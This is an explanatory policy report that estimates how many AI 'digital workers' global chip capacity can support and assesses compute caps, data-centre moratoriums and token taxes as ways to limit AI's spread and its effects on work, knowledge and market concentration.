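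AI's effect on public knowledge depends heavily on the instructions companies give their models and on what people would otherwise read. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. An accurate chatbot could improve on it, and cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer organisations.

AI also gives more people access to expertise. Studies of skill loss can miss this gain because they test people after taking the tool away. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may understand a tenancy agreement much better with AI than without it. AI can also teach directly. In a trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication with AI feedback, and their performance improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

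### More users or more capable models?

Of the four mechanisms, persuasion is the most clearly linked to a model's capabilities. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that frontier models beat standard campaign advertisements, and that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Simon describes a study of 19 models and more than 42,000 people in which larger models were more persuasive, but additional training aimed at persuasion mattered more. A compute threshold could therefore miss a small model tuned to persuade, though that model's influence would still depend on how many people it reached.

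Skill loss depends more on how people use a model than on how capable it is. Bastani and colleagues gave groups of students the same model, GPT-4, with different instructions, and the groups' exam results differed widely. Greater capability matters indirectly, because people can hand over more of their work and have less reason to check it.

Damage to sources grows mainly with the number of AI users. An investigation costs a newspaper the same whether 10,000 or 100,000 people read it. If the paper loses so many visits that it can no longer pay for the reporting, everyone loses that reporting, including people who never use AI. Convergence also increases with use, especially when most people choose the same few systems.

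As AI use spreads, people may check less of what they read, and the effects can be slow to appear. Suppose an article contains an error, and each of its 1,000 readers has a 1 per cent chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 23,000. If half the readers stop checking because they trust an AI summary, the chance that the error goes unreported is still under 1 per cent. It rises to 37 per cent if nine in ten stop, and to 90 per cent if 99 in 100 stop. The AI model is the same in every case, and a survey taken when half the readers had stopped would show almost every error still being caught.

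## How many AI workers can the world's chips run?

How far AI spreads depends partly on computing power, because every use of a model takes inference compute and the world has a finite number of AI chips. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 7 million people, counting only tasks that AI can do. Scaling this up to all the world's AI chips gives a few hundred million people. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the limit is rising fast.

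The unit in these estimates is the digital worker, meaning the amount of AI output that matches one human worker's day on tasks that AI can do. The number of digital workers depends on three quantities:

digital workers = FLOP available per day ÷ FLOP per token ÷ tokens per working day

The compute used to train a model doesn't directly determine how many AI workers the world's chips can run. A training-compute rule therefore limits the AI workforce only indirectly, for instance by discouraging developers from building models that can do more tasks.

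### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100 equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many low-precision operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2025. OpenAI used around 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, to run models, and the rest for training and experiments.

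An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that speed, 480,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. But chips run models at well below their rated speed. Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 per cent of it, which gives roughly 10^25 FLOP a day.

The chips fall short because they spend much of their time waiting for data, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes. A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Serving many users at once helps because they can share one fetch of the parameters. But the chip must still fetch a separate record for each user, and that record grows with the length of the text.

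Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters to produce a token. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so producing a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing 10^25 FLOP a day by these figures gives about 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

A second estimate, based on usage data, was near the bottom of that range. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. If each took 4,000 tokens, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and Epoch AI added a quarter for software that calls OpenAI's models directly, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day in July 2025, so the figure is at least plausible.

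### From tokens to workers

Converting tokens into working days is the hardest step, and Epoch AI did it in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch put at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 182,000 words (240,000 tokens) in an eight-hour day. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thinking, which may greatly overrate GPT-5.

The second way uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long software tasks take people and whether AI can do them. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Multiplying by eight gives 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a full working day.

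| Basis for the conversion | Tokens per working day | Digital workers on 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | About 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch AI's combined median estimate was 7 million AI workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

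An older approach compares chips with brains and gives a much lower number. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^25 FLOP a day is enough to match only about 100,000 brains. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough, and a model may not need as much computation as a brain to do the same work.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about tokens per task. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest, but it may need many more to debug a program. The number of tokens needed per unit of useful work is poorly measured, according to *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many models, used 7.3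 trillion tokens against 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read, so dividing total traffic by 240,000 would count a lot of rereading as work.

Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that, on tasks models can already do, an H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour, or two hours of work per chip-hour. Epoch AI's median estimate implies nearly five, since 480,000 chips running around the clock would do 7 million eight-hour days of work each day. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 2.5, which is fairly close agreement for figures this rough.

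### All the world's chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide, and about 16 million of them were operating, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The total sold is about 42 times the 480,000 in the OpenAI estimate. If all 20 million ran models as efficiently as OpenAI did in 2025, they could support about 290 million digital workers.

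The total of 290 million is an illustration of scale. It leaves no chips for training or research, and it includes chips that were not yet in operation. With only the 16 million operating chips, and the same 44 per cent share for running models, the total falls to about 100 million. The uncertainty also scales up, so the interval around 290 million runs from 17 million to over 12 billion. Milkweed puts the number of human knowledge workers at roughly 1 billion, well within that interval.

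A separate calculation suggests that 290 million is too high for the kind of work agents do. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 40 per cent of global AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that these chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The rate is highest for short questions and falls to the bottom of that range for an agent working through a large body of code, because the model has to keep more text in context.

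Five hundred million tokens per second is 43 trillion a day. At the token rates from METR's tasks, that would support about 5 to 54 million digital workers. If the remaining 60 per cent of the world's chips were equally productive, the total would be 13 to 135 million.

The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives an estimate of only 6.8 million digital employees worldwide in early 2026. It assumes that each one produces 57.6 million output tokens a month, or about 2.9 million per working day, which is within the range from METR's tasks. But one of its methods starts from AI companies' combined revenue, about $90 billion a year, and calculates how many digital employees that would pay for. This partly measures how much customers were buying, which can be much less than the chips could supply.

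### Estimates for 2027

OpenAI's computing power grew from 386,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the share of computing power used to run models and the efficiency stayed the same, 1.7 million H100 equivalents would support about 11 million digital workers instead of 7 million.

The newest estimate extends further into the future and uses a different method. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, because shortages of it limit how many chips manufacturers can make. They project how much memory will ship from 2025 through 2027, calculate how many chips it could go into, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They count each continuously running session of a model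 as one agent.

With today's most capable models, this hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about 4.2 times as long as someone on a 40-hour contract, so the agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

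These numbers are much higher than the earlier estimate of 7 million, but the two estimates measure different things. The 2025 figure converts tokens into human work, whereas the newer one counts the hours agents run. An agent may do a day's human work in an hour, or spend the hour on something useless. Li and Bye also warn that data-centre construction could delay the use of some of these chips.

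### How fast the limit moves

The number of digital workers rises when companies install more chips and when each chip does more work. Both are happening quickly.

Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew faster than computing capacity in the latest year, rising 4.6-fold compared with 2.6-fold. Li's measure includes chips' memory and how fast they communicate with one another, as well as their FLOP/s. A limit written in FLOP/s or H100 equivalents would miss improvements in memory and communication speed.

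Existing chips can also do more work as developers improve their software and get the same quality from smaller models. The best available measure of this gain is price. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games. The rate varies widely by test, and Epoch AI has elsewhere given a range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

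Price is only a rough guide to efficiency, since it also falls when newer chips are better value or companies accept lower profits. The table therefore shows three rates of improvement for OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents, with no new chips added. The first two rates are assumptions. The third is surely too high, because it treats the whole fall in price as extra work per chip.

| Growth in work per chip each year | Gain after three years | Digital workers on the same chips |
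|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 56 million |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 189 million |
| 13-fold | About 2,200-fold | About 15 billion |

Even at the slowest rate, the number of digital workers would grow from 7 million to 56 million without any more chips, so any proposal to limit AI by freezing the number of chips would need to account for this growth. If the number of chips also kept growing 2.6-fold a year, each result would be about 18 times as large, and the slowest case would reach almost 1 billion workers.

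All of this assumes that people keep using AI for work of the same quality as in 2025. In practice, developers and customers use much of the gain to get better answers, which usually take more compute.

### When models think for longer

Since 2024, developers have increasingly improved their models by letting them produce more tokens before answering. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) argues that this reduces the number of copies of a model a company can run. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks. At that ratio, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers would fall to 70,000, though each would be more capable.

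Ord notes that the company could instead run as many copies as before, each working 100 times more slowly. Either way, the chips do the same amount of work per day.

This could make the arrival of very capable AI less abrupt. If a model matches people at some job because of a larger training run and is cheap to use, its developer can sell millions of copies immediately and spend the profits on more chips. If the model reaches that level by running for a very long time on each task, it may at first cost more than the people it could replace. Policymakers would then see what it can do before it has much effect on employment.

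How much this reduces the AI workforce depends on which tasks get the extra thinking. Ord points out that users can save it for tasks that benefit, such as hard mathematical problems. If one task in a hundred gets 100 times the usual compute and the rest get the usual amount, the average roughly doubles, so the number of workers roughly halves. If every task got 100 times the compute, the number would fall by 99 per cent. Gains from longer thinking also often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

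The effect may disappear if developers use the extra compute during training instead. A company can let a model think at length, then train a new model on the results so that it gives similar answers with less thinking. Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the output of many runs of an earlier model, o1. Developers who do this use the extra compute before release, and can then run many copies of the finished model.

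Falling prices would eventually cancel out a one-off increase in thinking time. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a 100-fold increase in cost takes less than two years to reverse. If they fall 3-fold a year, it takes a little over four. The number of copies would stay low only if developers kept using each efficiency gain to make models think longer. They have little reason to do that for most routine work, because the answers are already good enough.

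### Tasks, quality, speed and demand

Seven million digital workers can't fill seven million jobs, because most jobs include some tasks that AI can't do, however many chips are available.

The quality of the work matters too. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Where AI does the job well, it is cheap. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer, before the cost of checking.

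A single total also doesn't show how fast each copy works. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its compute. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies would do at human speed, but the two workforces would be good at different things. One fast copy can finish a 50-day job in a day, while 50 slow copies can do so only if they can split the job into 50 parts and work on them all at once. In July 2026, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back progress even with millions of automated researchers.

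Finally, the number of AI workers in use depends on demand for their work. In May 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. If that continued, prices for the largest models would rise. Li and Bye see a risk that capacity will instead exceed demand by the end of 2027. If only a fifth of the new computing power served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would need $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year in revenue, but even their recent fivefold annual growth would bring them to only about $1 trillion. They would have to cut prices, find many more uses for agents, or leave chips idle.

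A shortage of chips wouldn't necessarily stop AI from spreading. Epoch AI expects that everyday users would switch to smaller models, which are improving quickly, while companies kept the largest ones for their most valuable work. Some uses need hardly any compute. If screening a job application takes 5,000 tokens, 1 per cent of OpenAI's estimated output in 2025 would have been enough to screen 38 million applications a day. A shortage that limited how many workers AI replaced could therefore still leave plenty of compute for many employers to rely on the same hiring model.

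## Could a cap, a tax or a building freeze limit AI's spread?

The number of AI workers depends on computing power, so a government could try to limit their number by making computing power scarce. Current proposals would cap how fast anyone may run an AI system, freeze data centre construction, or tax the use of models. The US Congress has adopted none of them. New York State and many American cities have paused construction, but mainly to protect their electricity and water supplies.

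### A speed limit for AI systems

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two international caps on AI computation. The total used to produce any model's output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, including the training of that model and of any larger model it learned from. No system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Both caps would bind the companies that build and host models, not the people who use them.

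The speed limit is a generous cap on inference. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP in a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 and 600 billion FLOP per token, so a similar model could produce 14 to 86 trillion tokens a day within the limit. Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI in 2025 was about 19 trillion.

How much the cap restricts a company depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre's definition divides the compute behind each output by the time since the previous one, counting only computations that could have affected that output. Two customers' separate chats don't affect each other, so on a literal reading each chat has its own limit. But for a model running at a steady rate, Aguirre also suggests using the speed of the whole cluster of chips as a shortcut.

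| What counts as one system | What 10^20 FLOP/s would allow |
|---|---|
| One copy of a model, writing at the speed of human thought | At least 20 million times the speed it needs |
| One cluster running one model | Roughly OpenAI's whole output in 2025, for every cluster |
| All the chips a company uses to run models | Roughly OpenAI's whole output in 2025, for every company |

The cap would limit the size of a company's AI workforce only under the last reading, and even then each new company would get its own allowance. About 400 systems at the cap would match the combined rated speed of every AI chip sold by the end of 2025.

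A regulator would also have to choose whether the cap applies to a chip's rated speed or to the operations it actually performs. The chips OpenAI used to run models in 2025 had a combined rated speed more than nine times the cap, but the operations they performed only slightly exceeded it.

These gaps matter less for Aguirre's own purpose, which is to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool that, "unless it is quite low", probably wouldn't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. For AI below the cap, he relies on licensing and on strict liability, which would make companies pay for harm even if they had not been careless. The liability would cover systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and exempt those that are weak, narrow or passive. A model that only scores job applications would probably be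 exempt, however many employers used it.

A much lower cap on each company's whole fleet would be a different policy, but Aguirre's enforcement system could support it. Under that system, chips in any cluster faster than 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The same hardware could meter inference, so a regulator could license a fixed amount of it. But the regulator would have to set that amount without knowing how much work it would allow, since GPT-5's token use on an hour-long task varied by a factor of ten.

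### A freeze on new data centres

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on AI. Under the Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment to supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. The freeze would cover both new sites and upgrades to existing ones.

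To lift it, Congress would have to end it expressly and pass laws that ensure the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent job displacement and to spread AI companies' wealth.
- New data centres don't raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities agree.

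The condition on displacement covers a harm that training-compute rules do not address. It is hard to see what law could ensure that AI displaces nobody, but Congress must also vote to end the freeze, so in practice it would decide when it had done enough.

Under a building freeze, existing data centres would keep running, and better software would let their chips do more work each year. Companies could also move chips from research to serving customers. OpenAI could have more than doubled its output in 2025 by moving all its research chips. So a freeze might at first slow the development of new models more than the spread of existing ones.

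The bill also requires the energy secretary to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, covering its finances, energy and water use, emissions, noise, jobs and wages. The reports don't have to include which models run there, who uses them or for what, so Congress wouldn't learn from them whether a data centre was doing work such as that of insurance clerks.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action on the Senate version after its referral to the Commerce Committee on 25 March. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Daly (2026) reported in March, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, that most lawmakers in both parties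 rejected the idea.

The November midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers but did not produce a majority for a freeze. Data Center Watch found that 16 per cent of the congressional winners it analysed supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government (2026, *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*). The Senate has since voted 73–25 to take up a broad energy bill that would make data centres pay for the power and grid upgrades they need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The bill would raise the cost of running data centres but would not stop anyone from building them.

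### Local pauses

Cities and counties have gone further than Congress. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders's Senate office counted more than 100 communities with moratoriums (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, 46 of them in favour of tighter controls, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium a week after the midterms, although nobody had applied to build a very large data centre there. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to the end of June 2027. The Memphis council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause and then passed a 135-day one.

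On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state with a statewide pause when Governor Kathy Hochul suspended certain state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research, and it doesn't affect projects that need only local permits or whose applications were already complete (the law firm Foley & Lardner, 2026, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*). It lasts until the state finishes an environmental review, which Hochul expects to take about a year. The legislature had passed a bill with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts, but it was still awaiting Hochul's decision in early September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

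Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). More states may follow New York. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that 12 of the 34 governors whose victories were clear by 6 November support bans or moratoriums.

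These pauses are mostly a response to electricity prices, water use and noise. A developer that paid for its own power station and recycled its cooling water could answer many of the objections and still run as many models. A local pause also doesn't reduce local use of AI, since an employer in Boise can send its work to a model running in Texas.

### Taxes on tokens and computing

A tax would raise the price of AI but let buyers decide how much to use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee proposed an excise tax on major AI companies in a 2026 House bill. A company would pay 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its AI revenue, whichever was more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5 per cent or less and would increase as unemployment rose above that level. The money would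 fund jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a similar levy of 3 per cent on revenue from the use of models.

At such rates, the tax would raise money but hardly slow AI's spread. A 2025 estimate put the cost of an hour's worth of debugging with GPT-5 at $1 to $10, so a 2 per cent tax would add at most 20 cents. Even for the $10 job, the tax would have to reach 400 per cent before the model cost as much as a $50 engineer.

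Linking the tax rate to unemployment makes sense if AI causes mass job losses, but the tax could fail to respond to subtler damage. A shortfall in hiring young people, like the one in the American payroll data, might barely affect the national unemployment rate. An ordinary recession would also raise the tax, even if AI had nothing to do with it.

Economists who favour such taxes mainly want to replace lost revenue and slow automation. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, and Brookings' *Future tax policy* warns that even modest displacement of workers could strain public finances just when more people need help. According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have advocated taxes on token generation and robots, among other things. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, calling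 a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation.

Some supporters also argue that the current tax system favours machines. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65 per cent on most wages but none on the tokens that replace a worker. They say a token tax of similar size would remove a subsidy for automation rather than penalise it. The rates in the House bill are well below that level.

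Opponents reply that slowing automation would eventually hurt workers. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that higher productivity lowers prices, which increases spending and investment and so creates jobs. It recommends funding training and better unemployment insurance instead. This argument relies partly on firms cutting their prices, but the French firms surveyed in 2026 did not expect to cut theirs significantly. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects more cautiously. It accepts that a large fall in demand for labour could cause fiscal problems, but notes that displacement is still limited and that nobody knows enough about such a future to rewrite the tax code for it now.

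A token tax is also a clumsy way to protect jobs. It would charge a researcher looking for a new drug as much as an employer replacing its clerks, if both used the same number of tokens. It would tax the use of AI as an assistant at the same rate as the automation of tasks, which the American data link to falling employment among young people.

### Which uses would survive a higher price?

A tax raises the price of AI by design. A freeze or a strict cap on whole fleets would also raise it, because computing power would become scarce and buyers would bid against one another for it. Either way, people would give up the uses worth least to them per token. In this invented example, the price rises from $2 to $60 per million tokens.

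| Use | Tokens | Most the buyer would pay | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of a lawyer's work | 500,000 | $200 | $1 | $30 |
| An hour of a call-centre worker's work | 500,000 | $20 | $1 | $30 |
| An evening of homework help | 50,000 | $2 | $0.10 | $3 |
| Screening one job application | 5,000 | $3 | $0.01 | $0.30 |

The call centre goes back to human staff and the student stops using AI, or both try a smaller model. The law firm and the recruiter keep using it. A thirtyfold rise in price protects lower-paid workers but not higher-paid ones, whose employers save the most by replacing them. Beginners might gain some protection because they cost less than experienced staff. Their advantage would be smaller if a model used far more tokens for senior work.

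Algorithmic monoculture would hardly change, because screening job applications takes so little computing. One system at Aguirre's cap could screen almost 3 billion a day even at the low end of its range, and a cap a thousand times lower would still allow almost 3 million.

The effect on epistemic erosion would be mixed. Students who used AI less might practise more, and some people might return to the websites that AI summarises. But summaries take few tokens, so search companies could probably keep providing them. Political persuasion by AI would also continue, since a chatbot could cost many times more than it does now and still be cheaper than a canvasser. People who use AI because they can't afford a lawyer or a tutor would be among the most likely to lose access.

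Gradual disempowerment may be the hardest of the four risks to reduce by making AI more expensive. Institutions would give up AI last in advising ministers, setting corporate strategy and lobbying, because these uses are worth a great deal per token, yet people steer a society through such work. A tax could at least fund support for people who had lost their wages. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) counts the disempowerment of citizens among the harms a token tax might reduce. But a government that relied on token taxes would gain revenue whenever AI replaced more human work, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about this change in governments' incentives.

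### Better software and servers abroad

Any fixed limit on computing weakens as developers get more work out of each operation. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a regulator would have to lower the cap by 60 per cent every year to hold AI output steady, and after three years an unchanged cap would allow about 16 times as much work. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems improved this fast, and his plan lets an international agency lower the limit.

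Taxes face the same problem. AI prices have been falling fast enough to cancel out a 2 per cent tax in about three days. A fixed charge per token would become a larger share of the price as prices fell, but a company could respond by designing its models to pack more text into each token. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks how anyone would identify a single token.

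Companies can also move their computing abroad. Opponents of the federal freeze say it would give China the lead in AI. The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would at first apply to most of the world. China could still make its own chips, and data centres already operating abroad could keep serving American customers. How much computing would move is unknown.

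Aguirre expects companies to evade local bans by moving elsewhere, so his plan depends on an agreement that includes the United States and China. Enforcement would be easier because one firm makes most of the relevant chips and another makes the machines that etch them.

A token tax can be harder to avoid by relocating. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose charging it at the point of sale, so a company would owe tax where customers use its model, wherever the servers are. They would use compute governance to help enforce it. But an employer could avoid the tax by downloading a free model and running it on its own chips, because no sale would take place. A high tax would encourage more employers to do that.

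### Time and bargaining power

Supporters of the freeze can accept most of these objections, because they present it as a pause. Sanders's office says it would "give democracy a chance to catch up". It would also give AI companies a reason to help pass laws on jobs, wealth and safety, because they couldn't build until Congress had acted. Without a freeze, they can keep expanding while Congress debates. Kulveit and colleagues' argument somewhat supports this approach, since people's bargaining power may be greatest before AI has taken over much of their work.

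Local opposition has already won some concessions. In March, large technology companies promised President Trump to supply their own power and pay for grid upgrades, according to Daly. Two days after the midterms, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities that host its data centres and asked policymakers for clear rules, ABC News reported. These promises concern electricity and local benefits, which most opponents had asked for. A freeze might also win protection for workers, but only if legislators refused to accept cheaper power alone.

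Companies that already own large data centres might also be in less of a hurry to get a freeze lifted than its supporters hope. A freeze would make their chips more valuable and keep out competitors, so they could earn more from each token while it lasted.

How long a freeze would delay AI's spread depends on how fast efficiency improves. If the number of chips grows 2.6-fold a year and the work done per chip doubles each year, the AI workforce becomes eight times as large in about 15 months. With a worldwide freeze on chips and the same efficiency gains, that would take three years, a delay of about 21 months. Faster efficiency gains would shorten the delay. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, so a law proposed at the start of the freeze and passed at that speed would not yet be in force when the workforce reached eight times its original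 size.

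## Does compute governance push society towards fewer models?

A building freeze would protect companies that already own data centres from new competitors. Critics of AI regulation expect ordinary compute rules to do the same in a milder way, and if they are right, rules meant to reduce AI risk could worsen algorithmic monoculture. The argument has four steps:

1. Safety tests, reports and licences cost roughly the same whatever the size of the developer.
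2. Large developers can absorb such fixed costs, while small ones leave the market or never enter it.
3. Fewer developers produce fewer base models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products.
4. With fewer base models in use, more decision-makers make the same errors.

The number of developers, the number of base models people use and the similarity of those models' outputs can change separately. One developer can sell several models, and many products can run on one model. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the example of Cursor, an American company that built on a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download. A customer who switched to Cursor for variety might end up with a base model they already used.

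### What compliance costs

R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* says that incumbents treat compliance as a cost of doing business, while smaller rivals may fail. How much this matters depends on the size of the cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules, the strictest version then under negotiation. The estimate covers five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system.

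| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The critics are right that the burden falls more heavily on small developers, since the share in the top row is 19 times the share in the bottom row. But all the shares are small. Even if the true costs were ten times higher, compliance would add only about 4 per cent to the cost of a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

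The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its estimate leaves out delays and legal risk. Still, leading developers' spending has since grown greatly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about €1.4 million every 20 minutes.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates of compliance costs, up to 17 per cent of the total cost of an AI system. These estimates are for systems such as a hiring tool, not base models, so they are more relevant to the number of products companies build than to the number of models. AI may make compliance cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that some rules could be written to take effect only once AI tools can automate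 compliance with them.

### Do such rules favour large companies?

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, shows how regulation can help large suppliers even without a large fixed cost. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these vendors for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, which raised concentration in the vendor market by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained market share.

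By the end of 2018, websites were using as many vendors as before. Johnson and colleagues think this was partly because websites had come to expect less enforcement, so the temporary fall doesn't show that strict enforcement would be harmless.

In this case, customers caused much of the harm to small vendors by dropping them to reduce their own legal risk. An employer might similarly buy AI from the best-known company because it trusts that company's lawyers. Exempting small developers from duties wouldn't necessarily stop customers from avoiding them.

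The exemption for models below the threshold, however, weakens the argument about fixed costs. The GDPR applied to companies of every size, while compute thresholds place their heaviest duties on the developers of the largest models. If those duties cost anything, they should slightly help developers below the threshold.

a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, doubts that thresholds based on compute or training cost will protect small developers, and prefers thresholds based on revenue. A fixed compute threshold does catch smaller companies as they use more computing power. Sastry and colleagues mention this problem in discussing identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of cloud computing, and recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

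Economies of scale would concentrate the market even without regulation. At the end of 2023, before the AI Act became law, The Future Society counted only six companies with models above 10^24 FLOP. A company that can raise €234 million for a model will rarely abandon it over another €1 million. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) instead predicts that diminishing returns to scale will let developers with much less money and compute catch up with the frontier. If so, the number of capable developers could rise regardless of the thresholds.

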